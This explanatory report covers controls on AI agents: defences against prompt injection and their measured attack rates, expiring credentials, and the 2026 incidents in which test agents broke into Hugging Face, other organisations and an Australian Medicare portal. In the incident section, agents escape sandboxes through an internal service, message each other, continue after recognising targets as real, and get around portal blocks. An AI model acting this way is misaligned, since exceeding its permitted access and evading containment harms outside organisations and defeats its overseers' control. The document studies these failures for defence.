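Garby and colleagues built an agent called RANDORI that always keeps the label checks on but allows an exception called endorsement, in which the plan marks one particular piece of outside data as trusted. The model writes these exceptions before any outside text reaches the program, and a reviewer can see them. The software that runs the plan comes with a machine-checked proof that data cannot lose its labels in any other way.

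RANDORI completed roughly twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its checks on. Across three language models, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. Excluding the 97 pairings in which planning alone should stop the attack leaves 2 successful attacks in 423 runs, or about 0.5 per cent, which is a fairer measure of what the labels add.

Both failures came from one task, in which the user told the agent to read a file and pay whatever it specified. The attacker had replaced the file's contents. As with the email that gave the wrong conference week, the task itself authorized the agent to act on what it read. Without endorsement, RANDORI blocked this attack but couldn't do the legitimate tasks that depend on a file. CaMeL's developers had reported the same kind of failure and treated it as outside what their design was meant to prevent.

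Protecting each agent separately is not enough to protect a group of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that text one CaMeL agent treats as untrusted can reach another agent as if it were a user's instruction. Their design, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and outside data between agents through separate channels. On a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents, 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. They ran these tests without any policies on the data, so the figures reflect only the separation of instructions from data.

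Permissions can also add up across a group of agents. One agent might be able to read patient records and another to email outsiders, although nobody meant to let any system do both. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes checking for such combinations before the agents are deployed. Wu (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, instead monitors information flowing between agents and tools while they run, and reports few false alarms.

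| Design and test | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Task completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% | About the same as without it |
| Progent, ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% | About the same as without it |
| CaMeL with policy checks, banking tasks | – | 0% | 37.5%, about half the rate without checks |
| RANDORI, banking tasks | – | 0.15% | About twice CaMeL's with checks |
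| CaMeL on each agent, groups of agents | 12.9% | 0.2% | – |
| Multi-CaMeL, groups of agents | 12.9% | 0.0% | Somewhat lower, least so for the strongest models |

The rows come from tests with different models and attacks, so they cannot be used to rank the designs. The AgentDojo figures are also becoming less informative, because newer models resist the older attacks without a defence. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested a recent model on a selection of AgentDojo's original cases, and none of the attacks succeeded, with or without a defence. On newly written cases, 17.5 per cent of attacks succeeded with no defence and 2.5 per cent with CaMeL, though CaMeL completed only 27.5 per cent of the tasks.

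PromptArmor, a tool that screens outside text, let through 7.5 per cent of the new attacks and completed 90 per cent of the tasks. Many users would reasonably prefer it on those figures. But every percentage in the comparison is a multiple of 2.5, which suggests about forty cases, so the difference in security may be only three successful attacks compared with one. Screening also doesn't guarantee that the next attack will be blocked, which matters more for an agent that can move money than for one that sorts newsletters.

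### Permissions that no attack has tried

Attack success counts only the harmful actions that a test attempts. A defence can score well while leaving other unnecessary permissions open. *Ajar* (2026) measures those directly. Its "over-privilege leakage" is the share of unneeded tool calls that a defence would allow, weighted by how harmful each would be:

$L = \dfrac{\sum_{c \in U \cap A} h(c)}{\sum_{c \in U} h(c)}$

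Here $U$ is the set of calls the task does not need, $A$ is the set the defence allows, and $h(c)$ is the harm that call $c$ could do. Suppose the Lisbon trip has ten unneeded calls. Nine are minor, with a weight of 1 each, and the tenth is a payment to a stranger, with a weight of 11. A defence that allows two minor calls has a leakage of 2/20, or 0.1. One that allows a minor call and the payment also allows two unneeded calls, but its leakage is 12/20, or 0.6.

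*Ajar* also measures the share of necessary calls that a defence allows, since blocking everything would bring leakage to zero. Of five defences tested on AgentDojo, two had almost equal leakage but differed by 37 percentage points in the share of tasks they completed. A system can therefore have tight permissions without losing that much usefulness. The measure is not perfectly stable, because a defence's leakage varied between runs on identical input.

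### Objections and measured costs

Permissions do little good if people grant all of them to save time. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* reports that one vendor found users of its coding agent approved 93 per cent of permission prompts. Those requests may all have been harmless, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness, but people who approve nearly every prompt are likely to stop reading them.

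The best reply is to ask users for approval less often. In Progent's AgentDojo tests, 6 per cent of rule changes needed approval. At that rate, a user whose agent changed its rules 500 times in a month would see 30 requests. It is also reassuring that attack success stayed at 1.0 per cent in the test where Progent approved every request, as the least careful supervisor would. That test does not cover a user who gives the agent her full login before it starts. An employer can guard against that with fixed rules for every task, which Progent allows to override any rules the user or the language model adds.

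Good policies are also hard to write. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when writing them by hand. Saltzer and Schroeder expected errors whenever a user has to translate what she wants to protect into a very different language. Having a language model write the policies removes much of that work. Attack success on AgentDojo stayed below 5 per cent with every model that Shi and colleagues tried as the policy writer.

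The model still has to interpret the request, and "Book my trip" might or might not include travel insurance. Overly broad rules are more dangerous than overly narrow ones, and people are less likely to discover them because everything appears to work. When the rules are too narrow, the agent gets an error and the user finds out.

The most serious objection is that agents become less useful. Strict data policies cause a large loss, and not only in CaMeL. Garby and colleagues report that TypeGuard, a system that checks an agent's code before running it, blocked all 105 attacks on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, but turning on its policies cut the number of tasks the agent completed from 15 of 21 to 8. CaMeL is also significantly slower than lighter defences, according to *ToolFence* (2026), because it has to write a whole program for each task.

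Some of that lost usefulness could not have been kept safely. The TypeGuard paper observes that many of the tasks need information to move in ways that no secure policy would allow, and it suggests asking the user to confirm those steps. The loss also seems to be shrinking, at least for multi-CaMeL, which reduced task completion less when it ran on more capable models.

An organisation can apply its strictest checks selectively. In their AgentDojo tests, Shi and colleagues let the agent use non-sensitive, read-only tools freely and had the language model write the rules for everything else. For the Lisbon trip, that would mean letting the agent read any hotel's page but tightly restricting whom it can email and pay. This would not have prevented the mistake over the week, because the error came from a message the agent was supposed to read and affected a payment it was supposed to make.

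## Authority that expires unless it is renewed

The permissions the researcher granted for the Lisbon trip expired on Friday, whether or not she remembered to withdraw them. Software usually enforces such a deadline through a credential, which is digitally signed data that a program presents when it asks for access. The mail server or database rejects the credential once its expiry time has passed. This is an enforced limit, like the battery that runs down in a self-deactivating mine. But software can often renew its own credentials, and then the deadline passes without anyone deciding whether the program should continue.

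### Tokens, certificates and revocation

Many online services manage permissions with OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a user give one program limited access to her account on another. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a calendar service that reads a traveller's itinerary from an airline, and notes that OAuth had to let access continue while the user was offline. This is convenient, but access can easily continue after the user has forgotten about it.

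A program using OAuth presents an *access token* each time it requests something from the service. It may also hold a *refresh token*, which it can exchange for a new access token without involving the user. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted guidance on both for federal agencies and their cloud providers. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025) recommends automatic renewal and a maximum life of one hour for access tokens, but allows refresh tokens to last longer.

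A short-lived certificate proves which program is making a request, while an access token shows what that program may do. A framework called SPIFFE issues such certificates to programs and replaces them automatically, so a company does not have to keep a permanent key in a file.

Revocation, which means cancelling a credential before it expires, can be slow to take effect. Many services check a token's signature and expiry time without contacting the issuer, so they cannot detect that it has been cancelled. Galluzzo and Regenscheid accept that immediate revocation everywhere is not always possible in such systems. Short token lifetimes partly make up for the delay. If the issuer cancels the refresh token, the last access token stops working within the hour.

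Revocation is harder when agents delegate to other agents. Some token formats let an agent make a more restricted copy of its token for a second agent without contacting the issuer. If the user then cancels the first agent's access, the second agent's copy may still work. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), written for the OpenID Foundation, an industry standards body, calls this problem "largely unsolved".

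### One credential from Monday to Friday

South and colleagues propose a "delegation token" for AI agents. The user signs the token, which identifies both the user and the agent, lists what the agent may do, and specifies when the token expires or how to check whether the user has revoked it. Because the token identifies both, a service could log that the agent sent a message and that the user had authorised it to.

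If the researcher's institute combined this proposal with ordinary OAuth tokens, her email agent's authority might run as follows:

1. At nine on Monday morning she logs in to the institute's identity provider, the service that confirms who people are, and registers the agent there.
2. She signs a delegation token that lets the agent answer colleagues and arrange meetings until five on Friday afternoon.
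3. The institute's authorisation server checks the delegation token. It gives the agent an access token that lasts an hour and a refresh token that lasts until the Friday deadline.
4. The mail server checks the access token whenever the agent sends a message.
5. Just before ten, the agent's software exchanges the refresh token for a new access token. It does this every hour, day and night, without asking her.
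6. If she changes her mind on Wednesday, she or an administrator can revoke the refresh token. The agent may still be able to send mail for up to an hour.
7. At five on Friday both tokens expire. The agent cannot renew them, and only the researcher can sign a new delegation.

The agent uses 104 access tokens during the week. Their hourly expiry is useful if someone steals one, but only the Friday deadline requires the researcher to decide whether the agent should continue.

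### The Salesloft Drift breach

In August 2025, thieves used stolen tokens to take data from many companies. The tokens belonged to Drift, a chatbot that businesses put on their websites. Salesloft, the company behind Drift, had connected it to customers' accounts at Salesforce, which stores sales and customer records. The thefts began as early as 8 August and continued until at least 18 August, according to Krebs on Security (2025), and did not involve a flaw in Salesforce's platform. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

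Salesloft announced a security problem on 20 August and asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would invalidate the old tokens. It did not mention then that anyone had stolen them. Google published its findings on 26 August in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Two days later, Google widened the warning because the thieves had also compromised tokens for Drift's email connection, and it advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised.

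The intruders were in Salesloft's development platform between March and June, according to a law firm's alert, *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. If they took the tokens during those months, the tokens still worked more than five weeks later. Customers had connected the chatbot once, and it stayed connected without anyone having to approve the connection again.

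Access tokens that expired after an hour would not have prevented this, because the thieves also had refresh tokens. If an administrator at each company had needed to renew the connection every week, tokens stolen in June would have been useless by August. But intruders who still had access to Drift's token store could have taken the new ones. Hundreds of companies would also have had to renew a website chatbot's access every week, and many would probably have tried to automate the chore.

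Revoking the Drift tokens stopped further access through them but could not undo the theft. Larsen, who co-wrote Google's notice, warned that the thieves might already have copied sensitive data. That data included passwords and access keys for other services, according to Field Effect's *Threat actors target Salesforce instances via Salesloft Drift integration* (2025). Revoking the tokens left those credentials valid, so customers had to find and replace them separately.

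### Ninety days, one hour, and one hour that renews itself

Suppose a thief copies a token at a random moment in its life and the victim revokes it $R$ days later. If the token lasts $T$ days and $R$ is no greater than $T$, the thief has access for an average of

$E = R - \dfrac{R^2}{2T}$

days. The second term accounts for tokens that expire before the victim revokes them. If revocation takes longer than the token's whole life, the average is simply $T/2$.

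The table below assumes that revocation takes 11 days, about as long as the Drift thefts lasted. It also assumes that the self-renewing credential's refresh token lasts 90 days and that the agent runs continuously.

| Credential | Average access if a thief copies the access token | Average access if a thief also copies the refresh token | Human decisions in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90-day token | 10.3 days | No refresh token | 1 |
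| One-hour token, renewed by a person | 30 minutes | No refresh token | 2,160 |
| One-hour token that renews itself | 30 minutes | 10.3 days | 1 |

The self-renewing credential is about 500 times better than the 90-day token against a thief who gets only its access token, but no better against one who gets both of its tokens. It also requires no more human decisions than the 90-day token.

Suppose that nobody steals anything, but on day 20 the agent misreads an instruction and starts sending confidential files to the wrong people. Its software keeps renewing the access token, because a renewal request from a malfunctioning agent looks the same as any other. The agent could continue for another 70 days unless someone noticed. A person who had to renew the token every hour might notice the problem within an hour, though she might also just approve the request. Automatic renewal removes that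 chance, so the hourly expiry protects only against theft of the access token.

Other methods can reduce the danger of token theft without interrupting the agent. An ordinary "bearer" token works for anyone who holds it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post on agent security, recommends tying a token to a secret key held by the agent, so that the token alone is useless to a thief. This doesn't prevent the agent itself from misusing the token.

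### When the task outlasts the token

Expiry is awkward for agents that work for days. South describes an agent that sets up a new employee over several days or weeks by ordering equipment, creating an identity in the personnel system and enrolling the employee in benefits. If a person had to renew the agent's authority every hour, three days of this work would need 72 approvals, about a third of them at night. The agent would either stop until morning or need someone on a night shift to renew its authority.

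South concludes that short-lived tokens tied to a user's login session do not suit such work, and that the agent needs a lasting identity of its own. But South acknowledges that this identity is a valuable target, since a thief who takes it over could act across many systems for a long time. Revoking one token would not be enough, so the company would have to remove the identity from every connected system.

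A lasting identity need not restore the standing authority that expiry was meant to remove, because an identity and its permissions can have different lifetimes. An employee keeps the same staff number for years, even if her key to the laboratory stops working every Friday. The agent could likewise keep its identity for the whole task but have permission to order equipment only on the day it places the order.

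Stopping an agent halfway can also cause harm. If its authority ended after it had opened the new employee's accounts but before it had restricted them, she could have access to files she should not see. There seems to be little measured evidence on how often such interruptions do damage. South's example is hypothetical, and South and colleagues only mention research into software that can check and reverse an agent's actions.

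One remedy is to ask for renewal early and let the agent do other work in the meantime. Under Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), an OpenID standard, the request goes to the user's phone or another trusted device with a message explaining what the agent wants to do. For example, while the agent waits for permission to pay a new hire an unusually large signing bonus, it can go on ordering their laptop. This works only if the remaining steps do not depend on the answer.

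Organisations could also time authority to expire between steps, so that no step is left half finished. If it expired mid-step, a narrower credential could let the agent complete or reverse that step and do nothing else. The automated car whose driver stops paying attention similarly keeps driving only long enough to stop safely. The designer would have to know in advance which steps are safe to finish, and a malfunctioning agent might do more harm by finishing a step than by stopping.

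### Approval fatigue

Frequent renewal can turn into routine approval. South expects that one user could have dozens of agents making thousands of decisions a day, and warns that people will approve requests by reflex. NIST compares this to a known login attack in which criminals send a victim repeated approval requests until he accepts one. It argues that agents which ask too often train their users to click "allow" to keep the work moving.

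These warnings are plausible, but neither source measures the effect, and the 93 per cent approval rate mentioned earlier does not establish whether it exists. A better test would be to plant a few harmful requests among the ordinary ones and check whether people miss more of them as the number of prompts rises. Evidence from login attacks may also not apply well to agents, because the victim of such an attack did not start the login, whereas an agent's user usually wants its task to succeed.

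Even without that evidence, a system can ask people for far fewer decisions and keep much of the protection. If a person renews the agent's authority every morning and its software renews the access token every hour, the person makes 90 decisions in 90 days instead of 2,160. On average, a thief who copies only the access token still has access for 30 minutes, and one who also copies the refresh token has access for 12 hours instead of 10.3 days.

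The right interval depends on what the agent can do. Galluzzo and Regenscheid allow organisations to require a new login instead of automatic renewal for sensitive processes, and suggest single-use tokens for high-risk applications. Such tokens could suit an agent that occasionally transfers large sums but would be a nuisance for one that sorts newsletters. South prefers to have people approve a policy in advance, with limits on spending and data, and to ask them again only when the agent attempts something unusual.

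### What is standard, draft or deployed

Developers can already give agents short-lived, narrow credentials, but the rules written specifically for agents are mostly unfinished. NIST reports that many developers instead give agents long-lived keys because this is the quickest way to get the agents working. They often leave the keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

| Status | Examples |
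|---|---|
| Standards and frameworks that developers can use now | OAuth 2.0, OpenID Connect (which adds login to OAuth), CIBA and SPIFFE |
| Drafts | OAuth 2.1, an OAuth extension for agents acting on behalf of users, and NIST's guidance on tokens |
| Commercial products | Identity systems for agents from Microsoft, Okta and others, which do not yet work together well |
| Research proposal | The delegation token of South and colleagues |

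Some drafts are already in use. The Model Context Protocol, a popular way of connecting agents to tools, follows the draft of OAuth 2.1. The protocol's first version had no authentication, and its developers added it after users raised the problem.

NIST's work on agents is still at an early stage. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys. It proposed starting with agents inside companies and leaving outside agents from untrusted sources for later. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). By November, NIST's cybersecurity centre had published a summary of the responses and was still inviting comments (NCCoE, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*). The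 centre plans to produce a voluntary practice guide with worked examples.

### What expiry does and does not limit

Expiry limits how long an agent can do damage, but not how much it can do in that time. An agent that makes two requests a second can make 7,200 before a one-hour token expires, and if each one deletes a customer's record, an hour is far too long. South therefore calls time-based expiry "ill-suited for high-velocity agents" and suggests limiting the number of operations as well. A token limited to 50 operations would stop this agent after 25 seconds.

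*Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a stricter version. Before each transaction, software checks the agent's authority and reserves the amount against limits on each transaction and on the running total. It then issues a credential that works once. The agent never holds a token it could use for something else, but the checking software has to be available for every transaction.

Expiry makes an agent's effects only slightly more predictable. The user has less change to foresee, because a permission written on Monday is more likely to suit the circumstances on Friday than three months later. But what the agent does before the permission expires depends on what the permission allows, so she cannot predict it from the expiry time.

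Expiry can lead to the reauthorisation that Norway's delegate wanted for weapons, but only if a person has to renew the authority and has enough information to decide whether to. If the researcher sees only a box on Friday for letting her agent continue, she will probably click "yes". If the box also lists the people whose meetings the agent declined, she can see that most are her own students and change the rule before she renews the agent's authority for another week.

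## AI agents that acted outside their limits in 2026

Permissions and expiring credentials mostly govern agents that customers already use. The best-documented failures of 2026 happened earlier, while AI companies were training and testing their models. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got into the computer systems of outside organisations, which nobody had intended. In several cases the limit that staff relied on was missing, but in the most serious case the agents got past one that was in place.

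### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and meant them to have no internet access or contact with one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tested the sandbox. The sandbox was an enforced limit, but by design it let agents install software through an internal service that had its own internet connection.

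The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took some private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. Hugging Face caught the intrusion, reported it to the police and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran code on the servers. On 21 July, OpenAI publicly accepted that its models were responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive said he saw no malicious intent.

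OpenAI had much earlier warnings. Agents first got unintended internet access on 26 May, and one of the company's teams noticed such access within days. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the internal service, security staff opened an incident, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume. The restart in effect reauthorised the tests, but the people who approved it did not realise the most important fact, that agents had been using the service to leave each other messages. By 8 July the agents were online again.

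OpenAI commissioned an outside review from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, but asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of the missed warnings in May and June therefore comes mainly from the company's own investigation.

After the isolation failed, the main barrier between the agents and Hugging Face was an instructed limit, which told them to attack a test target. One agent noted in its written reasoning that its task did not extend to Hugging Face and paused, then carried on after another agent posted "GO" on their shared message board. Other agents declined to take part. But because agents could share what they found, a single agent that ignored the limit could pass its access to the rest.

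The choice of tasks made this worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test (22 per cent), but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents that did most of the damage also used unusually large amounts of computing effort. Many kept going for days after they had the answer, because they expected the grading software to check how they had got it. A cap on each agent's time or effort would probably have stopped many of them sooner.

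### Tests connected to the internet by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reported that the company's Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The models were doing "capture the flag" exercises, in which they attack a fictional company to find a hidden piece of text. An outside firm, Irregular, ran the test environment. Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but the environment was online because of a misunderstanding between the two firms.

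Anthropic had told the models, wrongly, that they had no internet access. No one had instructed them to stay off the internet, and Anthropic had set no limits on where they could search. The false statement probably did more harm than saying nothing, because the models treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data, and continued after identifying the system as real. Another model, Mythos 5, published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. The newest model stopped once it identified its target as real, but it had already scanned about 9,000 others. Anthropic hopes this means that more advanced models behave better, but warns that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

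The earliest of these intrusions happened in April, so Anthropic took at least twelve weeks to find it. The company began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and notified the three organisations on 27 July. Neither of the two it could reach had noticed anything.

A similar accident happened with OpenAI's models at the same testing firm, Irregular. OpenAI said that Irregular had meant to isolate the tests but had misconfigured them. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the fictional target's name matched a real web address, and the model attacked the real site. Anthropic describes the same coincidence in its most serious case. The two competitors had both relied on Irregular's network settings, so their tests were exposed to the same mistakes.

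Google's Gemini may have been involved in a comparable incident. The Ukrainian news report *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* (bzh.life) states that the model entered three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test in May. The report does not describe the limits on the test, so the failure cannot be classified.

### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal blocked some of its requests, but Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "found a way around those blocks", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and the government called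 the impact minor.

The blocks were an enforced limit, but the government had set them, not the company running the agent. OpenAI's own limits are less clear. Its statement that its models "took actions we did not intend" does not establish whether it had told the agent to use only public data or had any technical means of enforcing that.

Emails released to the Australian parliament show how slowly the news travelled. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives this sequence, in Australian time:

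1. Early on 19 June (still 18 June in the United States), the agent enters the portal.
2. By 12 August, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident after a retrospective review.
3. On 10 September, OpenAI emails an address meant for security tips from the public.
4. On 11 September, almost 36 hours later, government staff see the email in a daily check.
5. On 15 September, they confirm the weakness and take the portal offline.
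6. On 19 September, the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it.

OpenAI took about eight weeks to find the intrusion and another four to report it. The government's own systems had not detected it. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the intrusion might have gone undiscovered without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He apologised and said that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first, but that it would now notify those affected even with partial information.

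So far OpenAI has answered to politicians and the public but not to a court. The Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report incidents quickly, and it will consider making it a crime not to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct.

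Albanese presented mandatory reporting as settled, but the recommendation is only that the government "consider" it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Legislation is due in 2027, and the government has not published the full review.

### Which limits failed

| Incident | Limit that people relied on | What went wrong | Time until the developer noticed |
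|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | No internet access, no contact between agents | Enforced, but failed | Nearly 8 weeks from first internet access to the alert |
| Anthropic's three organisations | No internet access | Missing through misconfiguration | At least 12 weeks for the earliest |
| OpenAI's models at Irregular | No internet access | Missing through misconfiguration | – |
| Medicare portal | The portal's own blocks | Enforced by the government, but failed; OpenAI's limits unclear | About 8 weeks |
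| Gemini, May | Unclear | Cannot be classified | – |

The Replit deletion in 2025 began with an instruction as the only limit on the agent. The Medicare case might have begun the same way, but none of these cases clearly did.

In a later case, instructions pushed agents towards a limit, and a technical block added partway through failed to contain some of them. In October the research firm Trajectory Labs told agents to obtain official answers to non-existent problems from a mathematics test owned by the research group Epoch AI, and never to give up. About 40 agents probed Epoch AI's live website for confidential information. The researchers then moved the experiment to a copy of the site, but some agents got back to the real one, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Epoch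 AI could not confirm.

### Why the incidents give no failure rate

Anthropic found six affected runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. The 141,006 are runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. A more useful rate would count only runs in which a connection was actually open, but Anthropic did not give that number. Four of the six runs also attacked the same company in the same exercise, so they are hardly independent.

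The public cases are also unrepresentative, because they include only incidents that companies looked for, found and chose to disclose, or that outsiders found first. In September, researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). By the October hearing, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents, but most of those incidents have no public account. A company that searches its records more thoroughly will also appear less safe.

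### What the companies changed

OpenAI paused some training of the models it was preparing for release. In late August, it was still holding back its largest planned training run. It began building stricter sandboxes and separating risky work from the internet. It also required monitoring of tool use during training and testing for models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in July. The monitors read the model's chain of thought, the text it generates as it works through a task, and alert staff to dangerous actions. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

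OpenAI also wrote clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which addresses the mistake of 5 July. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* that OpenAI paused training on its most capable models again in late September.

According to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), Anthropic temporarily halted training, tightened security and reorganised. It also promised to monitor test records continuously and check its contractors more rigorously.

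In September OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases for training runs. A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. A company would have to name the limits it relies on before a run starts, but how well this works would depend a lot on who judges the argument. OpenAI had tested its sandbox before July, so a safety case written in June could have cited those tests and still been wrong.

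### Whether better limits would have been enough

A working block on internet access would very probably have prevented the accidents at Irregular, because Anthropic's models went through an open connection and used basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords. But someone had to check that the block existed. Anthropic acknowledges that testing every route to the internet beforehand, or watching the logs in real time, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

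The Hugging Face case is harder to blame on poor enforcement. OpenAI had tested the limit, but the agents found previously unknown flaws, and they found more after staff rebuilt the service. This is good evidence that a fixed limit with any opening to a network also needs monitoring. It does not show that the agents could have escaped from a computer with no network connection, though such a computer would be less useful for tasks that need new software.

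Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. The July incident alone is not enough to establish that forecast.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company made that estimate in August, when it already knew what to look for. An alert also helps only if people act on it. In May, a team saw agents reach the internet, but nobody stopped the tests in response.

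Better behaviour by the models would reduce the number of attempts, but perhaps not enough. OpenAI found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT. If each run has a chance $p$ of breaking out, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent runs does so is

$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$

If the safeguards cut $p$, the chance of a breakout in a single run, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one breakout over 10,000 runs is still 63 per cent, and one may be enough if agents can share what they find.

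The Medicare case is different because an agent that researches public spending needs the internet, so its developer cannot simply disconnect it. A list of permitted sites would not have been precise enough, because the same portal held both public statistics and private files. Monitoring is more useful here. Kwon told the October hearing that an alarm now sounds when a model in training uses the internet in a way it should not, and that OpenAI had recently alerted the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. That alert was far faster than twelve weeks, but it still came after the agent had got in.

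OpenAI eventually wants monitoring systems that shut down the most dangerous activity without waiting for a person. Such a system would enforce a limit triggered by the agent's behaviour, and it would have the same problem with false alarms as the Patriot batteries. OpenAI's retrospective review covered billions of runs. A monitor that wrongly stopped one in every 100,000 harmless runs would stop 10,000 in every billion, and staff would have to decide which to restart.

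## Whether setting the limits makes a person accountable

In nearly every case so far, somebody chose or accepted the limits, from the timer on a Gator mine to the sandbox around OpenAI's agents. The argument for holding that person accountable is that they know what they have permitted and can find out what lies within the limits, even though they cannot know which object a weapon will strike or which message an agent will send. For example, someone who lets a weapon attack vehicles across a farming district at harvest time has little excuse if it hits a tractor, even if they didn't mean it to.

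### The duties of those who plan an attack

For weapons, Article 57 of Additional Protocol I supports the argument. It requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, to choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and to refrain from attacks likely to cause excessive harm. Fixing an autonomous weapon's target type, area and duration is a large part of planning the attack, so the person who fixes them seems to have these duties.

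Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, argues that the duties to take precautions are binding standards of conduct but do not require success. A commander who checks carefully may have complied even if the conclusion is wrong, but bombing on mere suspicion is a breach. The attacker must also update the information if time passes between the plan and the attack. An autonomous weapon lengthens that time, so a commander who sets a long duration takes on more checking. The ICRC likewise holds that instructions issued in advance are not sufficient precautions on their own.

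A state can be held responsible for breaching Article 57. But war-crimes law does not punish individuals just for failing to take the precautions the article requires, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Retaining human responsibility in development and use of AWS* (2022). A court could at most treat such a failure as evidence that a commander meant to hit civilians.

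### The responsibility gap

The main objection is the "responsibility gap", which the philosopher Andreas Matthias named in 2004. People normally answer for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. If a program keeps learning after its release, neither its maker nor its operator can predict its later behaviour, so Matthias concluded that neither could fairly answer for it.

Robert Sparrow made a similar argument in 2007. He argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for an atrocity committed by an autonomous weapon, because its programmers may have warned that it was unpredictable, its commander did not choose the victims, and punishing a machine makes no sense. He concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

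Limits narrow this gap. A soldier who lays mines that expire after four hours in a mapped field can foresee nearly everything they might do, though he does not know who will step on one. The objection remains strong for a system whose behaviour is opaque even within its limits. But the ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate a weapon without knowing which objects could trigger it. On that view, the commander's ignorance does not excuse her, because she was wrong to activate the weapon without that knowledge.

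### Intent when the harm was only a risk

Criminal courts also need to know the accused person's state of mind. SIPRI's table on unlawful attacks on civilians compares the two main treaties on war crimes, Additional Protocol I and the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court.

| State of mind of the weapon's user | Additional Protocol I | Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Aims to hit civilians | Covered | Covered |
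| Is practically certain that it will hit civilians | Covered | Covered |
| Foresees the risk and takes it anyway | Covered, according to the ICRC and international tribunals, but disputed | Disputed; many scholars exclude recklessness |
| Should have foreseen the risk but did not | Not covered | Not covered |
| Could not have foreseen it | Not covered | Not covered |

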